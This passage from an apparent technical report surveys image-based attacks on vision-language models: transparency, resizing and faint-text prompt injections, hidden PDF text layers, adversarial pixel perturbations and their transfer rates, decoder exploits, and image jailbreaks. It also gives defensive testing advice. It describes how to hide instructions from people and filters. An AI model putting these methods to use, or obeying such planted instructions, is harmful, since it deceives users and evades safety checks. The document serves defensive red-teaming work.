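The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from researchers who attack models through images. Chen and colleagues report that text-based prompt injection can succeed almost every time, even when the attacker has no access to the model's weights. In an earlier study they cite, text attacks that adapted to the model's responses beat every combination of model and defence tested. When Chen and colleagues tried older methods of writing instructions into pictures, these did much worse, with a best success rate of 18% against commercial models.

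When the user makes a clear request, such as reading a field on a form, a malicious image has to compete with it. To cause real damage, the image may also have to make the model produce an exact tool call, which can fail if a function name is misspelled. Many earlier image attacks had easier goals, such as changing a single word of the answer, or worked only when the user had asked for nothing in particular.

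A tester with a limited budget in 2025 would have had good reason to spend most of it on text. Text attacks were easier to write, they found serious failures, and nearly every system accepted text. Fixing those failures could also make image inputs safer when the image only carried words. The smaller number of image tests may therefore reflect reasonable priorities rather than carelessness.

But Chen and colleagues then put more effort into the image attack. Their method produced harmful tool calls at least 47% of the time on three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which newer models have since overtaken. Part of the gain came from an automated search that revised the attack after each failure. Another part came from rewording the planted instruction, which took much less effort. Before any search, the new wording raised the average success rate of a first attempt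 at a tool call from 8.7% to 31.7% across the models tested.

This weakens the case for leaving images until later. The older success rates reflected both how hard the models were to attack and how little work had gone into attacking them. If testers treat a low rate as a reason to put in less effort, the attacks stay weak and the rate stays low. Some of the new image attacks also succeeded where adaptive text attacks had failed, so even very thorough text testing would not have found those weaknesses.

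Testers may still have been right to prioritize text at the time. Chen and colleagues chose the goals and the older methods for their comparison, and researchers presenting a new attack have an interest in showing that it beats the old ones. Their results also concern planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about whether text or images work better for users seeking harmful help.

### Telling neglect from priority

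A tester deciding between one more image test and one more text test should compare

$$\frac{p_{\text{image}} \times h_{\text{image}}}{c_{\text{image}}} \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{p_{\text{text}} \times h_{\text{text}}}{c_{\text{text}}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the test reveals a failure the team did not already know about, $h$ is the harm that failure could cause, and $c$ is the cost of the test. The attack success rate is not a good substitute for $p$. If a text attack is known to work 90% of the time, running it again teaches the team almost nothing.

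Suppose an image test costs five times as much as a text test, one text test in 100 finds a new failure, and the failures are equally harmful. Image tests are then the better use of money if more than one in 20 finds a new failure. A developer can check this with a small trial. Finding nothing in 59 independent image tests would be evidence that the rate is below one in 20, because at that rate the chance of finding nothing is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The trial would cost as much as 295 text tests, which is modest for a large developer.

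Staying with text was a sensible priority for a company that had run a trial like this and found little. Without a trial, it had no estimate of $p_{\text{image}}$ and was guessing. The trial would need skilled attackers, since a test using the older wording could have made the models studied by Chen and colleagues look much safer than they were.

The best evidence would be dated records of such trials, showing the hours spent on each kind of input. Developers could publish these records without revealing how any attack works, but they may be reluctant to. The Tech Coalition warns that when a company reports more failures because it has tested more, outsiders can conclude that its product has become more dangerous. A developer that starts testing uploaded pictures properly will probably find new failures, and its first published results could make it look worse than a competitor that publishes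 nothing.

The public evidence on why image inputs have been tested less is mixed. The heavier testing of agents' screens fits a policy of testing where failures do most harm, and OpenAI's models were still failing many text jailbreak tests. But OpenAI has renewed its text tests sooner than its image test, and uploads that could lead to payments still get no separate score.

The next few system cards should help show whether developers have tested images less because they expected fewer failures or out of habit. Chen and colleagues' paper, which appeared at a security workshop in November 2026, gives developers a public reason to expect more failures from images. If they have been focusing on likely failures, they should now test uploaded pictures more. If they keep expanding the text tests but not the image tests, habit will be the better explanation.

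## What happens to an image file before the model sees it

Separate pieces of software prepare an uploaded image, such as an invoice, for an employee's screen, the safety filter and the model. An attacker may therefore be able to put something in the model's version that doesn't appear in the other two. A company that starts testing uploaded images has to find out which version its tests cover. Much of the problem lies in ordinary image-handling code, which testers can check without studying the model.

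### Decoding, colour and transparency

Some image files can be decoded in more than one way. For example, Claude receives only the first frame of an animation. If that frame lasts a fiftieth of a second and the later frames show an ordinary invoice, a worker who opens the file will notice only the invoice, which the model never receives.

Transparency leaves a similar choice. A PNG file can store a fourth number for each pixel, its opacity, which programmers call alpha. A viewer mixes the pixel's own colour $F$ with the background $B$ to get the displayed colour:

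$$C = \alpha F + (1-\alpha)B$$

The viewer displays a black pixel ($F = 0$) with 5% opacity on a white background ($B = 255$) as 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 255 ≈ 242, which is nearly white. Software that discards alpha passes on $F$, which is solid black. The worker would barely see letters made this way, but the model would receive them as clear black text. The mismatch can also hide text from the filter. Opaque black letters on a transparent page are easy to read in a white window, but a filter that fills the transparent areas with black gets only a black rectangle.

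*Transparency Attacks* (2024) describes images that use the alpha channel to show people one thing and machines another, such as an airplane that a machine identifies as a baby carriage. The attack fooled sixteen vision systems, including object detectors, image generators and OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision. In a follow-up test from February 2024, reported in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), GPT-4 Vision described a falling share price where people saw a rising one. GPT-4 Vision is long out of date, but a newer model has the same problem if the code that processes images before they reach it still mishandles alpha.

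Colour conversion can hide text from a filter too. Text-recognition software often works in greyscale, and a common formula for the grey value is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. Pure red letters (255, 0, 0) and a green background (0, 130, 0) both come out at 76. Most people could easily read the letters, but a filter using this formula would receive a blank rectangle.

### Metadata, cropping and compression

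OpenAI and Anthropic don't pass image metadata to their models, but the invoice assistant's own code may copy a caption or file name into the prompt. Testers can check for this by putting a different harmless code word in each field and searching the model's input for them. Discarding metadata can also leave an image in the wrong orientation. Phones often save a photo sideways, with a metadata tag that viewing software uses to rotate it. If the tag is dropped before the photo is rotated, the model gets a sideways invoice even though the worker sees it upright.

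Cropping matters when a model or filter accepts only square pictures. An A4 page measures 210 by 297 millimetres. Software that keeps the central square cuts 43.5 millimetres off each end, or 29% of the page in total. This can remove a supplier's bank details, which are often printed at the bottom. Adding blank margins instead keeps the whole page but makes the letters smaller.

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail. Chat services often recompress pictures, which usually weakens attacks that depend on the exact values of single pixels. A doctored invoice may therefore affect the model differently depending on how a supplier sends it, and a team that tests only through a chat service could miss an attack that works by direct upload.

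### How resizing can change a picture

Suppose the software reduces a page fourfold in each direction. Each pixel in the small picture then stands for a block of 4 × 4 = 16 pixels in the large one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15:

$$y_{i,j} = x_{4i+c,\;4j+c}$$

Here $x$ is the large picture, $y$ is the small one and $c$ is a fixed position within the block. An attacker can choose every pixel of the small picture by changing one-sixteenth of the pixels in the large one. On a white page, they could write text by blackening the pixel at position $c$ in each block that the letters cover. The model would receive solid black letters on white, but the worker would see at most a pale grey tint, because at full size those blocks have an average value of (15 × 255 + 0)/16 = 239.

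Averaging uses the whole block:

$$y_{i,j} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{a=0}^{3}\sum_{b=0}^{3} x_{4i+a,\;4j+b}$$

One pixel can now shift the result by at most 255/16, or about 16 levels, so the model receives the same pale tint of 239. To send it black letters, the attacker has to blacken all 16 pixels, which makes the letters visible to the worker too.

Many programs use methods in between. Bilinear resizing blends the four pixels nearest to the sampling point. Bicubic resizing blends 16 but gives most of the weight to the middle four.

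| Method, for a fourfold reduction | Pixels in each block that decide the result | Average value of the block at full size when the model receives black |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | 1 of 16 | 239 |
| Bilinear, without smoothing | 4 of 16 | 191 |
| Average of the block | 16 of 16 | 0 |

The risk also depends on how much the image shrinks. OpenAI's "low" setting shrinks the A4 scan about threefold in each dimension, so if the software used nearest-neighbour resizing, it would keep only one pixel in nine. Claude's standard tier shrinks the scan by a factor of only 1.16, so the same method would keep about 74% of the pixels and leave an attacker little room to hide anything.

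### Scaling attacks on deployed assistants

Researchers developed this attack against image classifiers, years before most assistants accepted pictures. *Decamouflage* (2020), which presents a way to detect such attacks, credits Xiao and colleagues with the first practical demonstration against widely used machine-learning software. It expresses the attacker's task as finding the smallest change $\Delta$ to an original picture $O$ that makes it shrink to a target picture $T$:

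$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{scale}(O+\Delta) \approx T$$

In *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), a picture of a sloth turned into a shark when software reduced it to 299 by 299 pixels, the size that a well-known classifier accepts. Some common programs were vulnerable with their default settings. An attacker could also make an image that shows people forbidden content at full size but looks harmless once a filter shrinks it.

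*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the weakness to how resizing methods weight some pixels more than others. The attack does not depend on the model, so it would work even on one that resisted every computed pixel perturbation.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, showed that the attack also worked on deployed assistants. It lists successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website, Gemini's programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company. The researchers first had to identify each system's resizing method. They used test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which each method distorts differently.

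In the main demonstration, a user gave the Gemini command-line tool a picture that looked harmless. The reduced version contained an instruction, and the tool sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool showed no preview, and the researchers had set up its connection to an outside service so that it could act without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio showed the picture at full size, so the user saw a different version from the one the model received.

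Trail of Bits showed that these systems were vulnerable, but it gives no success rates and includes no reply from Google or Genspark. Google's general account of its defences against indirect prompt injection lists user confirmation. Confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar leak, but the model would still have received a different picture from the one the user saw.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. The invoice assistant would then have to reject most photographed invoices, because Claude's standard tier accepts at most about 1.2 million pixels and a phone photo often has 12 million. Averaging is more practical, although Trail of Bits warns against relying on the choice of resizing method alone. Averaging also leaves the attacker's text as pale letters, which a model may still be able to read.

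### Text too faint for people to notice

In July 2026 DeepKeep, an AI-security company, announced an attack called InkJect that hides instructions in pictures in two ways. In one, the text is almost the same colour as the background. In the other, the text is skewed or distorted so that text-recognition scanners can't read it but the model can. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that DeepKeep found four models susceptible: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since superseded all four.

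In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access. The picture was in a public code repository, so the attacker never had to send it to the developer. DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack, but the announcement includes no response from either.

DeepKeep says that success rates varied between models, but its announcement shows only that the attack can work, not how often it worked or how faint the text was. DeepKeep also gives no figures for its claim that the models would have refused the same kind of attack as typed text. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a Russian news report, writes that all four models followed both kinds of hidden instruction. That is compatible with varying success rates if each kind worked at least once on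 each model. Antipov also describes a different task, in which the user asked the model to deploy a website from a repository. This could be a second test or a loose account of the first.

No model can read letters whose pixel values exactly match their background, so the text in a "white text on white" attack must be slightly off-white. In informal tests reported in *Visual prompt injections*, models often ignored low-contrast text. Text at 90% opacity worked about as well as solid text, but visibility fell sharply at 10% to 20%. Black letters at 10% opacity on white have a pixel value of about 230, which is darker than the 239 tint in the resizing example, so those models might well have missed the tint.

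InkJect and these informal tests could both be right, because models differ in how well they read faint text. A useful test would vary the contrast in small steps and record at each step whether people notice the text and whether the model reads it. It would also use the same picture with and without the text. *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a design of this kind, giving ten models 600 brain scans under five conditions, which included clean scans, scans with a visible radiology report and scans with text that people could not see. Comparing the visible and invisible versions separates the effect of the words from the effect of hiding them.

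An attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in an image if nobody looks at it. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports a demonstration by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, in which a proposed change to a software project included an image with instructions for a coding agent. A human reviewer may read the code but skip the image, and the agent opens it later.

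### Hidden text in PDFs and scans

PDFs allow a more complete mismatch between what a reader sees and what software extracts, because a page can contain both a visible picture and a separate layer of text. White text on a white page is invisible to the reader, but software can extract it perfectly. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that white-on-white text, an old trick for fooling search engines, has now appeared in a US court filing.

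*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge, but the extractable text also contained a sixth problem that was not on the page. The testers asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex to prepare worked answers. Both noticed that something about the document was odd, but solved the hidden problem anyway. The extra problem was harmless, so the test does not show that either assistant would have obeyed a dangerous instruction.

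Scanned invoices have a similar weakness. Many scanners run text recognition and save the result as an invisible layer behind the picture, but the two don't have to match. A supplier could leave the correct account number in the picture and put a different one in the layer. An assistant that read only the layer would pay the second account, while a worker who checked the page would see only the correct number. This would be fraud rather than prompt injection, but the same comparison between picture and text would catch both.

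The company could turn every page into a picture and ignore the text layer. That would remove text that leaves no mark on the page, but the model might then misread small digits that the layer records correctly. It would be safer to extract the text from both the picture and the layer, and stop the payment if the account numbers or amounts differ.

### Flaws in decoders and serving software

An attacker can also use an image file to exploit the software that opens it. Even a model with a perfect score on refusals and prompt injection would offer no protection, because the attack doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

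For example, some versions of vLLM, open-source software that companies use to run models on their own servers, had a flaw in how they handled invalid images. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, anyone who sent such an image received an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make them harder to attack, and this leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit a second flaw, in a JPEG 2000 decoder, to run commands on the server.

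GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains that the attacker could do this by sending a link to a malicious video, and that vLLM did not require a login by default. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attack needed no action by a user and could lead to full control of the system. The developers fixed it in version 0.14.1.

Software teams already know how to test for flaws like these. They feed a decoder huge numbers of malformed files and look for crashes, a method called fuzzing. They also check their library versions against public lists of known flaws, and run decoders in isolated processes that cannot reach the rest of the system. Developers can usually fix a decoder flaw permanently once they find it, unlike a weakness to prompt injection. The invoice company needs these tests even if it uses an outside provider's model, because its own software may decode each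 upload to make a thumbnail or run a filter.

### Checking what the model received

To investigate a wrong payment, the company should save the uploaded file, the pixels after the last conversion, any extracted text, and the versions and settings of the software that produced them. An outside provider may resize the image again. The company can avoid this by shrinking the invoice to a size the provider won't change, then saving that version before sending it.

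Software can check the saved pictures for resizing tricks by shrinking each upload twice, once with the method the assistant uses and once by averaging, and comparing the results. In the fourfold example, the hidden letters have a value of 0 in one version and 239 in the other. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes a related check, which enlarges the reduced picture and compares it with the original. Either comparison should look at small areas of the page. If the hidden letters cover 2% of it, the average difference across the whole page is only 0.02 × 239, or about five levels, which ordinary blurring could easily mask.

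Trail of Bits also recommends showing users the picture the model will receive, including in command-line tools. A preview would let the worker see the black letters produced by a resizing or transparency trick. It would help less with faint text, and not at all when an agent fetches pictures with nobody watching. The preview must also be large enough to read, because shrinking it to a thumbnail would create another version that differs from the one the model receives.

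The filter should examine the same pixels as the model. If it squeezes an A4 page into 299 by 299 pixels to save time, each pixel covers about a millimetre of the page's height, and small print becomes illegible even if nobody has tampered with the page. Even with identical pixels, the filter and the model may read different words, as DeepKeep found with skewed text. Testers can measure this difference by submitting pages with harmless code words in different sizes, angles and contrasts, and counting the words that the model can repeat but the filter misses.

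## Small pixel changes that alter a model's behaviour

Even if the worker, the filter and the model all receive the same pixels, an attacker may be able to control the model's output by changing those pixels too slightly for the worker to notice. The attacker uses a model to calculate the changes, so the attack needs no hidden text or fault in the image-handling code. The attack usually works on a model whose weights the attacker has. Researchers report very different results on commercial models, whose weights are secret, and why those results differ affects what a company should test.

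### How the search works

Suppose $x$ is the picture of the invoice, $q$ is the typed request and $y$ is the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a set of changes $\delta$ that makes $y$ as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \log p(y \mid x+\delta,\ q) \quad \text{such that} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to one colour value of one pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Researchers usually write $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of 255, the highest colour value. A limit of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8, so a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Even a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are far too many permitted versions to try at random.

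With the weights, the attacker can instead calculate the gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the probability of $y$. Developers use the same mathematics in training, where they hold the examples fixed and adjust the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. If $g_i$ is the gradient for one value, the total effect of a small change is roughly

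$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \ \le\ \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|,$$

and the attacker reaches the maximum by moving every value to its limit in whichever direction helps. Each change does very little, but 150,528 of them add up. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out. If all the gradients were the same size, its typical effect would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. This is why a model can cope well with noisy photographs and still fail against a computed change. The formula is accurate only for small steps, so the attacker recalculates the gradient and repeats the process many times.

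Text is harder to search this way because there is nothing halfway between two words. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Henderson and colleagues ran the same attack with an image and with text, and the text version took about 12 times as much computation.

An attacker without the weights can either estimate the gradient from the model's outputs or compute the picture on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Estimating the gradient by testing one colour value at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single step, so methods such as the one in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) change many values at once.

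### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first described these altered pictures, known as adversarial examples, in 2013 and 2014. Early work concentrated on classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reports that a decade of research had shown that attackers could almost always find a picture that produced a wrong label of their choice.

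With vision-language models, attackers could try to cause a wider range of behaviour. Qi and colleagues started with a photograph of a panda and searched, within a limit of 16/255, for changes that made the open model MiniGPT-4 likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The altered image also made the model comply with harmful requests on unrelated subjects that it would usually have refused. Carlini and colleagues made four open models produce chosen toxic phrases in every attempt. They started from random static and set no real limit on the changes, so their experiment showed how much control an image can give an attacker, but not whether the attacker could hide the changes in an ordinary photograph.

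*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) then showed that an attacker may not need the whole model. Its attack used only the image encoder.

These results raised the possibility that someone could compute one picture on an open model and use it against every commercial assistant. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their pictures always worked on the models they were computed against, and almost never on any others. This held even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model, and when a single picture was computed against eight models at once.

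Attacks did transfer between closely related models. The researchers attacked one model and then tried the picture on three others that had started from identical parts and received some extra training data. A score for how harmful and useful the answers were rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on those three, compared with about 87.5% on the model they had attacked. A picture computed against eight close relatives of a target usually worked almost as well as a direct attack. It failed on one target, whose developers had trained the connection between the encoder and the language model in a separate first stage.

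Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable jailbreaks, and other researchers have reported some. Qi and colleagues found transfer among the three models they studied, although Schaeffer and colleagues describe that result as more toxic output rather than a full jailbreak. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) computed one picture against several models and report that it also worked on designs they had not used. Their method succeeded in up to 93% of attempts on some models. They aimed for answers that open with a phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here it is", which is a simpler target than a full set of harmful answers.

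### The JaiLIP study

A more recent white-box attack comes from Florida International University. Mia and Amini (2025) describe it in *JaiLIP*, which they presented at a machine-learning conference that year. Instead of setting a fixed limit for each pixel, they minimise a sum of two parts:

$$\text{average squared change to the picture} \;+\; c \times \text{difficulty of producing the harmful text}$$

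The number $c$ sets how much visible damage the attacker will accept in return for a stronger effect. The tests used two open models, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. An automated scorer flagged 33.7% of BLIP-2's responses as harmful with a clean picture and 69.2% with an altered one. For MiniGPT-4 the figures were 28.0% and 66.4%. The best result from an older method with a fixed limit was 64.0% on BLIP-2 and 57.1% on MiniGPT-4.

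In a second test, the researchers asked 150 questions about transport and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The share it judged harmful rose from 30% to 75% for BLIP-2 and from 47% to 85% for MiniGPT-4. In the university's own account, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (2026) describes the effect as nearly doubling the number of harmful responses and warns small businesses that use open or lightly protected models.

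The warning is reasonable, but the experiment is limited. Both models gave many harmful answers even before they were attacked, so their safeguards were already weak. In the one example the paper prints, BLIP-2 was asked for a way to roll through stop signs without being caught on camera. Before the attack, it repeated the question instead of refusing. With the altered picture, it gave a list of steps that included coming to a complete stop.

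The changes may also be easier to see than the paper's word "imperceptible" suggests. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered picture scored 0.474, compared with 0.598 for the older method with a limit of 16/255. Mia and Amini did not test commercial models, transfer to other models, or compression, so their results apply mainly to open models under direct attack.

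### Two sets of results on commercial models

Several teams report that attacks meant to change how a model describes a picture transfer to commercial models at high rates. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which alters a picture so that surrogate encoders produce vectors like those for a different, target picture. M-Attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When a separate team ran it with a single surrogate for *DarkLLM* (2026), it succeeded in 34% to 66% of attempts on five commercial models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reached success rates of up to 93% on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying the attacked model while making the picture.

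The most useful figures for newer models come from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which improved M-Attack. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, the improved attack succeeded in 60% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 across 100 pairs of pictures. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, it succeeded in 53% of attempts on Astra. In a separate comparison, success on Astra rose with the limit, from 13% at 4/255 to 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255.

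Chen and colleagues' attack with readable text succeeded at rates of 47% or more on commercial models, but their attacks with computed pixel changes rarely worked. They tested three transfer methods on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each method was given 100 tasks where the image had to make the model reveal a specific private detail and 100 where it had to make the model issue an exact tool call. They report a 0% success rate on every model for two of the methods, even with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The third, CoTTA, succeeded on at most 1% of the private-detail tasks and 10% of the tool-call tasks.

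| Attacker's goal | Source | Success on models the attack was not made for |
|---|---|---|
| Description resembles the target picture | Zhao and colleagues | 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Description contains every keyword for the target picture | Zhao and colleagues | 20% on GPT-6 Astra, 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Model reveals a specific private detail | Chen and colleagues | 0% to 1% |
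| Model issues an exact tool call | Chen and colleagues | 0% to 10% |

### How the goals could explain both

A tool call has to be exact, whereas many different descriptions can count as correct. If the target picture shows a dog on a beach, "a puppy near the sea" and "a brown dog running on sand" are both acceptable. Suppose a tool call is 40 tokens long and an altered picture gives each token a 90% chance of being correct. If the chances are independent, the whole call is correct only $0.9^{40}$ of the time, or about 1.5%. The same picture could easily produce a description with the right general meaning.

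The two goals also depend on different parts of the system. Many encoders learn from similar captioned pictures, so a change that makes one encoder produce "dog" vectors may well do the same in another. The exact wording of an answer depends much more on the language model, and Chen and colleagues point out that models differ in how they split text into tokens, format conversations and follow instructions. Their attack also had to compete with users' specific questions about documents, whereas the attacks on descriptions had no competing request.

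Comparisons within single studies support this explanation, because the attack and the model stay the same and only the standard for success changes. On Astra, 69% of Zhao and colleagues' descriptions contained at least a quarter of the target's keywords, but only 20% contained all of them. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), M-Attack fooled one model in 73.3% of attempts but produced the intended target in only 23.1%. The attacks in *ADVEDM* (2025) aimed at chosen objects within a scene, a goal of intermediate difficulty. Their success rates fell by roughly 20% and 30% between partly known models and commercial ones, but stayed well above zero.

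The difference in goals may not fully explain the difference in results. Chen and colleagues did not run Zhao and colleagues' method, and some older transfer methods also fail to change descriptions. AttackVLM, from 2023, changed the description in at most 3% of attempts on Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. CoTTA, at 10%, was the only one of the three methods that worked at all. It pushes the picture's vectors towards those of a picture of a written instruction, which is closer to changing a description than to forcing an exact string of tokens. A direct comparison would test both goals with the same altered pictures on the same models.

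An attacker without access to the invoice assistant's model, or a closely related one, currently looks unlikely to force a payment with a computed pixel change. Changing the model's description of an image is more plausible, and could still cause harm if a filter used that description to decide whether an upload was safe. Making the model misread an account number, which none of these studies tested, falls somewhere between the two in likelihood. The attacker needs the model to read particular digits, but the model would copy an account number into the payment anyway, so the attack doesn't have to override the user's request.

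### Choosing tests

A company that builds on an open-weight model should run white-box attacks on the finished product, including any extra training it has done. Attackers can download the original weights, which gives them a model closely related to the product. Extra training offers some protection, but how much is hard to predict. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, a picture that scored about 87.5% on an early version of a model scored about 40% after two more rounds of training, compared with 30% with no attack. But pictures made against several related models transferred well. If a product combines a public encoder with a private language model, its tests should include attacks on the encoder alone.

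Unlike the developer of a closed model, its customers can't run white-box tests, but they can run transfer tests. These should use several surrogates. Adding two surrogates raised Zhao and colleagues' success rate on Astra from 60% to 73%. The tests should also cover several goals, such as a false description, a misread digit, a harmful answer and an unauthorised tool call, with a separate result for each.

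Testers should then repeat the attacks after resizing and compression. If software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by averaging each block of 16 pixels, random changes of 8 levels up or down mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 2 levels. But an attacker who expects the resizing can shift all 16 pixels in a block the same way, which preserves the full change of 8. Resizing an existing attack picture will miss some attacks designed this way, so testers should also compute new pictures with the resizing included in the search.

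JPEG compression gave little protection in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Saving the pictures at a quality setting of 75 cut the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 97% to 82% but barely changed it on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7. Passing the pictures through a diffusion model that partly redraws them cut success to 8% or less on all three models at the strongest setting. Redrawing would be a risky defence for invoices, though, because it might change the digits.

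People are not a reliable check either. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to look for changes in a mix of clean and altered pictures. Participants spotted 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and wrongly flagged 2% and 7% of the clean ones, respectively. Speckles might stand out more on a mostly white invoice than on a photograph, but an office worker would not usually be looking for them.

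### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that a particular method, with a given amount of effort, did not find one. Chen and colleagues' zero successes in 100 tasks are statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% for the same method on similar tasks, but that limit does not apply to a better method. For example, a tester who had tried only AttackVLM on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have measured a success rate of 1% or 2%, while Zhao and colleagues' method reached 97% on the same model.

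Carlini and colleagues measured how often attacks miss real weaknesses. They first used brute force to find text inputs that made GPT-2, a small and old language model, produce a chosen output, so they knew a solution existed in every case. They then ran two leading text attacks on the same problems. The better one solved 11%, and only 31% when allowed to change ten times as many tokens.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a weakness, and runs an attack that finds existing weaknesses 11% of the time. If the attack fails, the chance that the weakness exists is still

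$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.89}{0.5 \times 0.89 + 0.5} \approx 47\%.$$

If the attack found 90% of weaknesses, the same failure would lower the chance of a weakness to about 9%. The value of a negative result therefore depends on the share of weaknesses the attack finds, which testers have to measure separately.

Image searches are generally stronger than those text attacks, but they also fail. In the JaiLIP study, the older method made BLIP-2 produce slightly fewer harmful responses with a limit on pixel changes of 64/255 than with 32/255. Every picture allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a perfect search for the most harmful picture would have done at least as well with the larger limit. The method searched for a picture that made certain sentences likely, which is only an approximate guide to harmful responses in general, and it may not have found the picture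 that made those sentences most likely.

The same caution applies to models that look unusually strong. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attack with a chosen target succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision, a small open model, when the limit on pixel changes was generous. On Phi-3.5-Vision, it succeeded around 2% of the time whatever the limit. Phi may be harder to attack, or this attack may suit it badly. Testers can check by removing the limit, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. If a white-box attack still fails to change the description, the attack's search is probably broken. If it succeeds, testers can lower the limit step by step and try other attacks before they describe the model as robust.

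## Harmful requests made through images

A user can ask for forbidden help without computing pixel changes, by photographing a handwritten request or uploading a picture that changes what a harmless question means. These requests are jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

Harmful requests made through images take three forms. In a written request, the picture contains the text of the request, as when an office worker photographs a note asking for a convincing fake invoice. In a combined request, the picture and the typed words are harmless alone but harmful together. The worker might upload a manager's signature and ask the assistant to put it on an approval form. In an image-dependent request, the picture holds information that words cannot replace. A user might upload a technical drawing of a weapon and ask how the parts fit together.

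Testers can tell the three forms apart by replacing the picture with text. A transcript preserves a written request completely. A short description, such as "my manager's signature", is enough to reveal the harm in a combined request. With an image-dependent request, even a long description would not let a text-only model give the harmful answer. The distinction matters because a defence that works against one form may not work against another.

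### The same requests, typed and pictured

The most direct way to compare images with text is to send a model both versions of the same request. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, did this for Appen, a company that supplies data and human ratings to AI developers. They had 26 experienced red teamers write 363 matched pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair using a picture and the other typed. Of the 726 prompts, 334 concerned illegal activity, 256 unethical behaviour and 136 disinformation.

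In May and June 2025 the researchers sent every prompt to four models as a single message. Seventeen people rated the 2,904 answers from 1, "not at all harmful", to 5, "extremely harmful", without knowing which model had answered or whether the prompt included a picture. The team later sent the same prompts to a newer model from each of the four developers, and 12 people rated the new answers. The two rounds produced 82,256 ratings of eight models.

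In the first round, typed prompts succeeded slightly more often on average (35%) than prompts with pictures (31%). The team's later paper, which covers both rounds, repeats this conclusion, but the rates for individual models in its main text suggest the opposite. Each cell below gives the rate with a picture first, then the rate for typed text.

| First-round model | Original paper | Later paper, appendix | Later paper, main text |
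|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% / 30% | 9% / 30% | 6.7% / 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% / 14% | 5% / 12% | Both below 3% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% / 64% | 61% / 63% | 72% / 63% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% / 32% | 47% / 31% | 36% / 32% |

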